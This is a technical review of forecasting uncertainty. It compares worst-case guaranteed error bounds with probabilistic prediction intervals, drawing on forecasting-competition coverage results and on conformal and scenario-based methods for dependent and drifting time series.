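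The difference between the guarantees is much larger than the difference in accuracy. Milanese and Novara note that repeated forecasts lose the optimality guarantee. The error bound also becomes useless. With their constants for the real sunspot series, the basic version's one-year bound is at least 27.5. Each further step multiplies the bound by the slope limit of 5.5, so it is at least 151 after two years and nearly 700 million after eleven, although the series stays between 0 and 160. The direct predictor has a slope limit of 7 and a regressor error of 5, so its eleven-year bound is at least 35. That bound depends on the limit of 7. The data did not contradict this limit, but it is far below the 5.5¹¹ that the one-step limit would allow.

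## Guaranteed bounds compared with probabilistic prediction intervals

A guaranteed bound covers every outcome if the noise and the function stay within their assumed limits, while a 95% prediction interval covers 95% of outcomes if the probability model is right. Both depend on their assumptions, which can fail even when a bound is called guaranteed.

The coverage of a 95% prediction interval is an average over many forecasts. An interval that contains 99% of outcomes in four years out of five and only 79% in the fifth still averages 95%, even though it misses most often in the year when the forecaster most needs it. A guaranteed bound holds in every year, as long as the noise stays within the assumed limits.

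A guaranteed bound covers any number of forecasts at once. With twelve monthly 95% prediction intervals and independent misses, the chance of at least one miss in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. For a 95% chance of no misses all year, each interval would need 99.6% coverage. With normal errors, that means widening each interval from ±1.96 to ±2.86 standard deviations.

A single outcome outside a guaranteed bound proves that at least one assumption was false, whereas a single miss is no evidence against a 95% interval. But no number of outcomes inside the bound can confirm the guarantee. If 59 independent outcomes all fall inside, the forecaster can only rule out a miss rate of 5% or more, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a miss rate of 0.1% or more with the same confidence takes about 3,000 outcomes, all inside the bound.

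### Ninety-nine readings of a constant

A guaranteed range need not be wider than a 95% interval, even though it has to cover more, because the two methods may use different information. Suppose a forecaster has 99 readings of a constant, with independent noise uniform between −1 and 1.

The guaranteed range runs from the largest reading minus 1 to the smallest reading plus 1. Its half-width averages 2/(T + 1) for T readings, as given earlier, or 0.02 for 99 readings. The usual 95% confidence interval around the sample mean has a half-width of 1.96 × 0.577/√99, or 0.11, where 0.577 is the noise's standard deviation. The guaranteed range is wider than the confidence interval in fewer than one data set in 10,000.

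| Method | Average half-width for the constant | Average half-width for the next reading |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible range, noise limit 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| Feasible range, noise limit 1.1 | 0.12 | 1.22 |
| Feasible range, noise limit 1.5 | 0.52 | 2.02 |
| Data-independent bound, noise limit 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 95% interval from the sample mean | 0.11 | 1.14 |

The feasible range is so narrow because it uses the noise limit, which the interval around the mean does not. A statistician who knew that the noise was uniform could also use the limit. The true constant would then be equally likely to lie anywhere in the feasible range, so the middle 95% of that range would be a valid 95% interval, with an average half-width of 0.019. When both forecasters have the same knowledge, the average half-width of the guaranteed range is only 0.001 larger than that of the 95% interval in this example.

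These results depend on the noise limit being correct. Overstating it by 10% makes the range slightly wider than the confidence interval, and a limit of 1.5 makes it more than four times as wide. After 9,999 readings, the confidence interval narrows to ±0.011, but the range with a limit of 1.5 is still ±0.5. The data-independent bound stays at 1 for any number of readings.

For the next reading, most of the width of both kinds of interval comes from the new noise in that reading. The formula that assumes normal noise gives ±1.14, which is wider than the guaranteed ±1.02 and includes readings that cannot occur. A 95% interval based on the correct distribution would be about ±0.96.

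### When the assumptions are wrong

If the forecaster sets the noise limit at 0.99 instead of 1, some constant still fits the readings in 74% of data sets. But the range contains the true constant only if none of the 99 noise values exceeds 0.99 in size, which happens in 37% of data sets. Half of the reported ranges are therefore wrong, although the wrong ranges miss the constant by less than 0.01. The confidence interval does not use the limit, so its coverage stays at 95%.

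Dependence between noise values does more harm to the confidence interval. If consecutive noise values have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation fades geometrically as values get further apart, the standard error of the sample mean is about three times what the formula gives. The "95%" interval then contains the constant only about half the time. The feasible range remains valid because the noise still never exceeds 1.

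The probabilistic interval does even worse when the sensor is biased. Suppose the noise is uniform between 0 and 1, which satisfies the limit of 1. The sample mean is then about 0.5 too high, and because the readings vary less, the interval calculated from their standard deviation is only ±0.06, so it almost never contains the constant. The feasible range is much wider, running on average from 0.01 below the constant to 1.01 above it, but it always contains the constant.

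The bias does not affect the accuracy of a forecast of the next reading, however, because that reading has the same bias. The statistical interval for this forecast is ±0.57 around the sample mean and covers practically every reading that can occur. The guaranteed range is ±1.51, nearly three times as wide, because it allows for a change in the noise that does not occur.

Neither method accounts for a change in the process itself. If the constant rises by 0.5 just after the last reading, the next reading has a 24% chance of falling outside the guaranteed ±1.02 and an 18% chance of falling outside the normal formula's ±1.14.

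### A simulation with normal noise

Milanese and Novara tested whether their slope-limit method is too cautious by applying it where the standard statistical assumptions hold exactly. They simulated 200 series of 150 values each from the linear sunspot model, with independent normal noise of variance 50. They used the first 100 values of each series for fitting and forecast the last 50. The competing autoregression had the correct form, so they only had to estimate its coefficients.

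| One-step forecast | Root-mean-square error | Largest error, average over the series |
|---|---|---|
| Slope limit, basic version | 8.9 | 23 |
| Slope limit, local version | 8.5 | 22 |
| Autoregression of the correct form | 7.2 | 18 |

Milanese and Novara call the loss of accuracy surprisingly small. The slope-limit errors are 18 to 24% larger than the autoregression's, but most of the error comes from fresh noise, which no method can avoid. Subtracting the noise variance of 50 from the squared errors leaves about 29 for the basic slope-limit version, 22 for the local version and 2 for the autoregression. So the slope-limit method was much worse at learning the function, although the noise makes the total errors look similar.

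These figures compare point forecasts, so they are of little use for comparing interval widths. With the correct model, a 95% interval would be about ±14, less than half as wide as the basic version's guaranteed bound of at least ±30. That bound assumed a slope of at most 2, which was correct because the real function's slope is about 1.6. It also assumed that the noise never exceeds 4.2 standard deviations, which was false because normal noise has no upper limit.

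### The Lorenz test

Carnerero and colleagues compared interval widths directly on the Lorenz system, a set of three differential equations with chaotic solutions. They forecast one of the three variables 0.1 seconds ahead from its last two values. They added no noise, so the uncertainty came from the limited data and from whatever those two values don't determine about the future value.

Their own predictor scores each candidate for the next value by how much the candidate and the current regressor, taken together, differ from the stored data. It considers all the weightings of the stored data that reproduce both, and the score is the smallest combination of squared and absolute weights among them. The candidate's probability falls exponentially with this score, at a rate set by a constant c, and the ends of the interval are percentiles of the resulting distribution. A larger c gives narrower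 intervals, so they chose the largest c that still gave the target coverage on 1,000 validation points.

Carnerero and colleagues compared their predictor with quantile regression and with Milanese and Novara's slope-limit method. Quantile regression fits a separate line for each end of the interval by penalising errors above and below the line unequally. For the slope-limit method, they tuned the noise and slope limits until the bounds contained the target share of the validation points. The table gives results for 1,000 further test points, with interval widths relative to those of their own predictor.

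| Target coverage | Stored points | Their predictor, coverage | Quantile regression, coverage | Quantile regression, width | Slope limit, coverage | Slope limit, width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 91.4% | 82.9% | 1.50 | 89.6% | 1.43 |
| 90% | 350 | 89.9% | 82.6% | 1.58 | 91.0% | 1.28 |
| 90% | 500 | 90.7% | 84.1% | 1.60 | 91.2% | 1.27 |
| 80% | 200 | 80.6% | 74.5% | 1.42 | 81.6% | 1.51 |
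| 80% | 350 | 80.6% | 72.7% | 1.27 | 79.0% | 1.22 |
| 80% | 500 | 81.0% | 76.3% | 1.50 | 81.0% | 1.24 |

The slope-limit intervals came close to their target coverage every time, and in five of the six rows they were narrower than those from quantile regression, which also missed more outcomes. But the comparison put quantile regression at a disadvantage. It fits lines, which cannot follow a nonlinear system, and Carnerero and colleagues describe using the validation points to tune coverage only for the other two methods.

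The tuned slope-limit intervals were no longer guarantees, because the tuning allowed up to a tenth or a fifth of validation outcomes to fall outside them, and a guaranteed bound must contain every outcome. The results show that the envelopes can produce reasonable 90% and 80% intervals. Carnerero and colleagues did not report a true worst-case bound, so the results don't show how wide one would have been.

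### Coverage in forecasting competitions

Measuring the coverage of ordinary prediction intervals requires many series, which the M competitions provide. Spyros Makridakis began these contests in 1982, and entrants forecast values that the organisers hold back. The first used 1,001 series, the M3 (2000) used 3,003 and the M4 (2018) used 100,000, many of them from business and economics.

*Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* found that roughly the expected share of observations fell outside the intervals when the models were fitted to past data. When the models were used to forecast, the share was much higher for most series, methods and horizons. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, similarly explains that intervals tend to be too narrow because models often forecast less accurately than their fit to past data suggests.

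Later tests measured the shortfall. *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a post on the statistician Rob Hyndman's blog, Hyndsight, cites results for exponential smoothing, a family of methods that give recent observations more weight. The results come from *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods*, by Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues. In *Forecasting in social settings* (2020), Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos tested newer software on the M1 and M3 series. *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023) reports how many M3 outcomes fell below various percentiles of the forecasts. The last two rows of the table come from its counts for ARIMA models.

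| Source | Method | Stated coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyndman and colleagues | Exponential smoothing | 95% | 71 to 87% |
| Makridakis and colleagues | Exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 95% | As low as 76.8%, never above 95% |
| Makridakis and colleagues | FFORMA, a weighted combination of methods | 95% | 94.5% on average |
| *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* | ARIMA | 90% | 73 to 90%, depending on the type of series |
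| *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* | ARIMA | 98% | 84 to 96%, depending on the type of series |

At worst, then, a nominal 95% interval missed more than one outcome in four, instead of one in twenty.

Hyndsight lists four sources of uncertainty: random noise, the parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the process will continue as before. Standard intervals usually account for only the noise. Makridakis and colleagues think that ignoring uncertainty about the model is probably the biggest problem. They add that most intervals assume normal errors, and usually cover too few outcomes when extreme errors are more common than under a normal distribution.

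Ignoring the error in estimated parameters matters more at long horizons. In Hyndsight's example, a series of 50 values changes at each step by an unknown constant plus noise of variance σ². Over h steps, the noise contributes a variance of hσ². The forecaster estimates the constant from 49 changes, with variance σ²/49. The forecast adds this estimate h times, which multiplies its error by h and contributes a further variance of h²σ²/49. Including this term widens the interval by 1% one step ahead and by 35% forty steps ahead. Without it, a 95% interval forty steps ahead covers only about 85% of outcomes, even though the model is correct.

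An average over horizons can hide such errors. Doornik, Castle and Hendry (2020), in *Card forecasts for M4*, found that standard intervals for yearly data were too wide one year ahead and too narrow six years ahead. In the standard formula, the variance grows as 1 + ρ² + ρ⁴ + …, where ρ is the estimated coefficient on the previous value. They got better coverage by making the interval's width grow as 1 + ρ + ρ² + …, the series for the worst-case error in the previous section. With ρ = 0.9, the highest value they allowed, the six-year interval is 4.7 times as wide as the one-year interval, compared with 1.9 times under the standard formula. This probably works better because a model that gets the trend wrong errs in the same direction every year, so its errors add up instead of cancelling.

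*The M4 Competition* (2018), the organisers' paper, reports that the two most accurate methods also specified their 95% prediction intervals correctly. FFORMA, which came second, combines the intervals of several methods, using weights chosen for both coverage and width.

The M4 organisers ranked 95% intervals by a score that adds the interval's width to 40 times the distance by which an outcome misses it, then adjusts for the scale of the series. For an interval with a stated coverage of 1 − α, the multiplier is 2/α. *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (2019) gives these scores for standard methods on the yearly, quarterly and monthly M4 series. Lower scores are better. ARIMA scores 5% worse than exponential smoothing at 80% coverage (9.00 against 8.56) and 23% worse at 95% (18.45 against 15.03), so the choice of model matters more for the extremes, where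 there are the fewest data to check it.

Correcting intervals with a model's past errors also helps. In *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*, Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026) tested four such corrections on 14,407 monthly M4 series. All four improved a score for the whole predicted distribution, by up to 4.6% on average over horizons of one to twelve months. The researchers did not measure coverage.

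The poor coverage of standard intervals does not by itself justify guaranteed bounds. A feasible set accounts for uncertain parameters and does not assume a normal distribution. If the forecaster limits only the slope, the set also allows for many different models. But it includes a change in the process only if the assumed limits allow for one, and limits estimated from calm years can fail just as a statistical model can.

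### Which decisions each suits

When the cost rises gradually with the error, the forecaster needs probabilities. Suppose an unsold item costs a shop €1 and a missed sale costs €4. The shop should add stock until the chance of selling one more item falls to one in five, which is the 80th percentile of demand. If demand is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the shop should stock about 108 items, with an expected cost of €14. Stocking for a "worst case" of 4.2 standard deviations, as in the simulation above, requires 142 items and raises the expected cost to €42.

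Retailers make thousands of such decisions. *The M5 uncertainty competition* describes a contest in which entrants forecast nine percentiles of sales, from the 0.5th to the 99.5th, for each of 42,840 Walmart series. Even the widest interval these percentiles give leaves out 1% of outcomes. Zaborowski and colleagues list weather, finance, epidemics, energy and supply chains as other fields where decisions need probabilistic forecasts.

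A guaranteed bound is useful when a limit must never be crossed, such as the critical temperature in a reactor. A controller that makes one decision a minute makes 1,440 a day. If each decision has a 0.1% chance of letting the temperature cross the limit, this will happen more than once a day on average. A bound is also useful against an opponent, such as the evasive pilot in Schweppe's tracking problem.

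To guarantee a bound, the forecaster needs limits from outside the data. An engineer may get them from a sensor specification or a physical law. Makridakis and colleagues point out that social scientists usually have little theory about the mechanism behind their data, so a hard limit on next year's sales or prices is often a guess. A worst-case bound for such a series can still serve as a stress test of what would follow if the noise reached a stated size, but the forecaster should not present it as a guarantee.

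The interval score from the M4, where lower is better, allows a rough comparison of guaranteed and 95% intervals. Suppose the forecaster knows the function exactly. If the noise is uniform between −1 and 1, the best 95% interval has an expected score of 1.95 and the guaranteed interval scores 2, so the guarantee adds little to the score when the noise has a sharp physical limit. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, it has no such limit. The 95% interval then scores 4.7, while an interval of ±4.2 scores 8.4, nearly twice as much, and the noise can still fall outside it.

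## Giving worst-case bounds a stated coverage

A forecaster who does not trust the assumed limits on noise and slope can still forecast a central value plus or minus a margin, as bounded-error methods do, but choose the margin to cover a stated share of outcomes. Interval predictor models, probabilistic scaling and conformal prediction all do this without assuming a particular noise distribution. In their basic forms, they do assume that new observations come from the same source as the old ones and that the order of the observations does not matter, and time series often violate both assumptions.

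### The narrowest band around the data

An interval predictor model assigns an interval to each regressor. Campi, Calafiore and Garatti (2009), in *Interval predictor models*, choose a family of bands and find the narrowest band in it that contains every observation. In the simplest case, the band has the same half-width everywhere and its centre is a formula with n unknown coefficients. The forecaster chooses the coefficients that minimize the largest residual, and that residual is the half-width.

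This half-width is the smallest noise limit that fits the data (0.886 for the series 2, 3.6, 4, 5). Campi and colleagues ask how often a new observation will fall outside the band, rather than treating the half-width as a limit on the noise.

Suppose the N observations are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Then exactly n + 1 of them lie on the edges of the band and determine it. Now add a new observation and fit the band again. If the new observation was outside the old band, it must be one of the n + 1 that determine the new one. If it was inside, the band doesn't change. Each of the N + 1 observations is equally likely to be among those n + 1, so

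average miss rate = (n + 1)/(N + 1)

With one coefficient and three steps, as in the four-value series, the average miss rate would be 2/4, or 50%. Even this figure relies on the steps being independent, which they are not in an autoregression.

The miss rate of a particular band may be higher or lower than this average. Garatti, Campi and Carè (2019), in *On a class of interval predictor models with universal reliability*, prove that the chance of it exceeding p is exactly

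sum over i from 0 to n of C(N, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i observations from N. This is also the chance of getting at most n heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

For 99 readings of a constant, n is 1 and the band runs from the smallest reading to the largest. It misses 2% of new readings on average. The chance that it misses more than 5% is

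0.95⁹⁹ + 99 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁸ ≈ 0.006 + 0.032 ≈ 0.039

If the noise is uniform between −1 and 1, the half-width averages 0.98, compared with 1.02 for the guaranteed range in the previous section, which never misses if the noise stays within the assumed limit.

Garatti and colleagues fit seven coefficients to 250 points. The band covers 96.8% of new points on average, and the chance that it covers less than 90% is about 0.00001. The 2009 paper gave only an upper limit on this chance. For 250 points that limit is greater than 1, so it gives no information. Lowering the limit to 0.00001 would take nearly 500 points.

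These figures hold whether or not the chosen formula resembles the true relation, but a poor formula gives a wide band. In the example, a polynomial gave a half-width of 0.55 and a sum of sines and cosines gave 0.39, with the same coverage guarantee. A forecaster who compares both and keeps the narrower band has to add their chances of failure, which gives 0.00002. To choose among 100 such models and keep the total at 0.00001, the forecaster needs 309 points instead of 250.

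The forecaster can also leave some observations outside the band. Campi and colleagues simulated 300 observations, about 2% of them outliers shifted up or down by 1. Discarding ten observations cut the band's average half-width from 1.04 to 0.18 and lowered the coverage they could guarantee with 99% confidence from 93.5% to 86.4%. The formula accounts for each deletion, provided that the forecaster fixes the number of deletions in advance or adds up the chances of failure for every number considered. With a hard noise limit, deleting inconvenient observations weakens the guarantee by an unknown amount.

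Campi and colleagues see it as a serious restriction that Milanese and Novara's method requires a known slope limit. Their own method instead assumes that the data are independent and come from an unchanging distribution. Daily river flows are plainly not independent, though a generous slope limit might hold for them.

### Scaling an existing bound

Probabilistic scaling starts with a finished predictor and a rough guess s(w) of how large its error tends to be at regressor w. Mirasierra and colleagues collect N independent observations that were not used to build either one. For each observation, they divide the absolute error by s(w). The error bound at any w is then s(w) times the r-th largest of these ratios.

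Let p be the acceptable miss rate and δ the acceptable chance that the true miss rate is higher than p. It is enough to take

N ≥ (7.47/p) · ln(1/δ)

and to set r to pN/2, rounded down. For p = 5% and δ = 0.000001, this gives N = 2,065 and r = 51. As Carnerero and colleagues note, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/p, because rare errors take many observations to measure.

The guess s(w) can be one of the worst-case bounds from earlier sections. Doubling s(w) everywhere halves the factor that multiplies it, so the final bound does not change. Scaling could therefore replace the constant c that Cadahía and Bravo set to 1 in their trials, if suitable held-out data were available. Tuning the slope-limit envelopes on validation points, as in the Lorenz comparison, is similar but omits the confidence calculation.

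The formula for N does not include the number of coefficients in the predictor. The predictor and s(w) are fixed before the held-out observations arrive, so the N ratios are independent draws of one quantity. The forecaster uses them to choose a single number, the factor. How often a new ratio exceeds the r-th largest of these N depends only on r and N, whether the predictor is a straight line or a neural network with a million coefficients.

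An interval predictor model uses the same data to choose the coefficients and the width. With 1,000 coefficients, it would need about 20,000 observations for an average miss rate of 5%. Scaling avoids this, but the forecaster still needs separate data to train the predictor, and a badly trained predictor will have a wide bound. Comparing 50 candidate predictors on the same held-out data only raises the number of observations needed in the example from 2,065 to 2,649.

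### Ranking past errors

Conformal prediction sets the half-width to a past error chosen by rank. In the split version, the forecaster fits a predictor to one part of the data and records its absolute errors on the rest. For a coverage of 1 − p with N recorded errors, the half-width is the error with rank (1 − p)(N + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With 99 errors, a 95% interval uses the 95th smallest and a 99% interval uses the largest.

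The method requires the errors to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are the main example. If 99 past errors and the next one are exchangeable, each of the 100 is equally likely to be the largest, so the next error exceeds all the others with a probability of 1%, or less if ties are possible. The largest past error therefore covers the next one with a probability of at least 99%, but not 100%, because the next error can be larger than all the past ones. For 99.5% coverage, the rule would use the 100th smallest of the 99 past errors, which does not exist, so the interval has to be infinitely wide.

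The similarity to the narrowest band is not a coincidence. In scenario optimisation, an engineer looks for the cheapest decision that satisfies one constraint for each sampled case, perhaps after discarding a few cases. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, show that conformal ranking is a problem of this kind with one unknown, the half-width. The engineer minimises the half-width while keeping it at least as large as every past error except the r largest. The average miss rate is then

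(r + 1)/(N + 1)

The band with n coefficients has n + 1 unknowns, including its half-width, so n + 1 appears in its formula. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) also treats interval predictor models and conformal prediction as scenario problems.

*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) extends the connection to more general ways of discarding cases. Suppose the final decision depends on only a few of the retained cases, and removing any other retained case leaves it unchanged. A new case can then violate the decision only if it would have been discarded, or been one of those few, had it been in the sample. Calafiore says the result is useful mainly as an interpretation, since scenario theory already provided the numerical bound.

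### Average coverage and confidence in one sample

The 99% in the conformal example is an average over many sets of 99 past errors, each followed by one new error. A forecaster has only one set, and its largest error may be small by chance. The chance that the interval's true coverage is below 99% is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%.

If the errors are independent with a continuous distribution, the binomial formula gives the coverage the forecaster can claim with a chosen confidence. The formula uses r, the number of errors larger than the half-width, in place of n.

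| Half-width | Average coverage | Coverage with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95th smallest of 99 errors | 95% | 91% |
| Largest of 99 errors | 99% | 97% |
| Largest of 299 errors | 99.7% | 99% |
| 950th smallest of 999 errors | 95% | 94% |

Mirasierra and colleagues make the second kind of claim. Their bound, the 51st largest of 2,065 errors, has an average coverage of about 97.5%. This is 2.5 percentage points above 95%, which makes it almost certain that the actual coverage is at least 95%.

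For a joint claim about several forecast steps, Calafiore adds up the miss rates and, separately, the chances that each step's claim is wrong. The steps need not be independent. For a 95% chance of no misses in twelve months, each month needs 99.58% coverage, only slightly more than the 99.57% needed with independent misses. Conformal prediction can provide this with 239 past errors for each horizon, nearly 20 years of monthly forecasts. Being 95% confident of that joint coverage requires over 1,300 independent errors per horizon.

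### Coverage at a particular regressor

The coverage in both kinds of claim is also an average over regressors. Mirasierra and colleagues simulated data in which the noise is larger when the input x is far from zero, and used the best possible predictor. The bound they computed from 2,065 held-out observations, with no allowance for x, was ±10.77 everywhere. The exact 95% range is ±3.4 at x = 0 and about ±13.4 at x = 2.5, the edge of the data. The fixed bound therefore covers practically every outcome in the middle but only 88% at the edge.

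Letting s(w) vary with the regressor helps. Mirasierra and colleagues estimate the typical error at each point from the squared errors at nearby past regressors, then multiply it by a single factor. This factor fully corrects an estimate that is too low by the same proportion everywhere, but if the estimate is too low only at the edge, the interval still misses too often there, even though its average coverage is right.

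### Dependent observations

In a time series, neighbouring errors tend to be similar, so changing their order would change their joint distribution. Even so, conformal intervals often come close to their stated average coverage. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, explain why for series whose distribution does not change over time. If the forecaster trained the predictor on separate data and the predictor uses the last L time points, then for any suitable gap g,

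coverage ≥ 1 − p − (g + L)/(N − L + 1) − 2β(g)

Here N is the number of observations available for calibration. The number β(g) measures the dependence between two parts of the series separated by g observations, and is zero if the parts are independent.

The proof deletes a block of errors long enough to make the two remaining parts nearly independent. The forecaster can then swap these parts almost as if they were exchangeable. Deleting the block hardly changes the ranks because it contains only a few errors from a long list.

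Suppose there are 1,000 observations, the predictor uses three past time points, and observations separated by a gap of ten or more are independent. The loss of coverage is at most 13/998, or 1.3 percentage points, so a 95% interval covers at least 93.7% on average. Barber and Pananjady also show that for some series the loss is nearly a quarter of what the bound allows, so no general bound of this form could be much tighter. If the training data come immediately before the calibration data, the bound must be larger, because the first few errors may depend on the fitted predictor.

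Dependence does much more harm to claims of high confidence. If the 2,065 held-out errors come in runs of ten identical values, they contain only about 206 separate values, and the 51st largest error is the sixth largest of these. The chance that the interval covers less than 95% then rises from under one in a million to about 5%, although its average coverage for a forecast in a new run is still about 97%. A stated confidence of 99.9999% for a time series therefore depends heavily on the errors being independent.

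Campi and colleagues give a version of their result for series in which observations more than M steps apart are independent. Their proof tests the band only on observations that far apart. For a band with four unknowns, guaranteeing 90% coverage with 99% confidence takes 223 observations under their formula for independent data, and about 3,300 under the formula for dependent data if M is 9. Most series have no distance beyond which dependence is exactly zero, so even the larger number is usually approximate.

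### Leaving out a window

Splitting the data leaves fewer observations for fitting the predictor, which is a problem when the series is short. The jackknife avoids the split by using leave-one-out errors, each from a predictor fitted to all the other observations. *Leave a Window Out* (Jiang, Barber and colleagues, 2026) shows that with dependent data, the coverage of the resulting intervals can fall arbitrarily far below the stated level.

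In the simulation, each observation is the sum of two successive random shocks, and the predictor averages what followed the two most similar past observations. The data points just before and just after the omitted one each share a shock with it. When the observations have many components, these two points are usually the most similar, and both help to predict the omitted value. A real forecast has no later observations to use, so its error tends to be larger than the errors recorded for omitted points.

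Jiang and colleagues address this by omitting the observation and a window of those that follow it, then fitting the predictor to everything before and after them. The window should be at least as long as the dependence in the series. They prove that coverage stays close to the stated level if the dependence fades and removing a window changes the fitted predictor very little. With 200 observations and a target coverage of 90%, their method had about the same coverage as split conformal prediction and smaller prediction regions.

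The same problem could affect the weighted forecasts described earlier. Cadahía and Bravo tuned their predictor with leave-one-out errors, but in an autoregression the next few regressors contain the omitted output, so intervals based on those errors could be too narrow.

### Drift

More past data do not help if the process changes after the forecaster has set the interval's width. If normally distributed errors become 20% larger, a 95% interval covers only about 90% of outcomes. The β(g) term in the formula for dependent series does not account for this change, because the formula assumes a stable distribution.

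Some methods handle a changing distribution by giving more weight to past observations that resemble current conditions, but their guarantee is exact only if the forecaster knows how the distribution has changed. Others adjust the interval as outcomes arrive. In a method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, the forecaster aims for higher coverage after each miss and slightly lower coverage after each success. The share of misses then approaches the target even if the process keeps changing. This guarantee holds only in the long run, so the intervals can miss repeatedly just after a change and be too wide later, which offsets the misses.

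A bounded-error forecast doesn't require a stable distribution. Its bound still holds if the errors grow by 20%, as long as the noise and the function's slope stay within their assumed limits.
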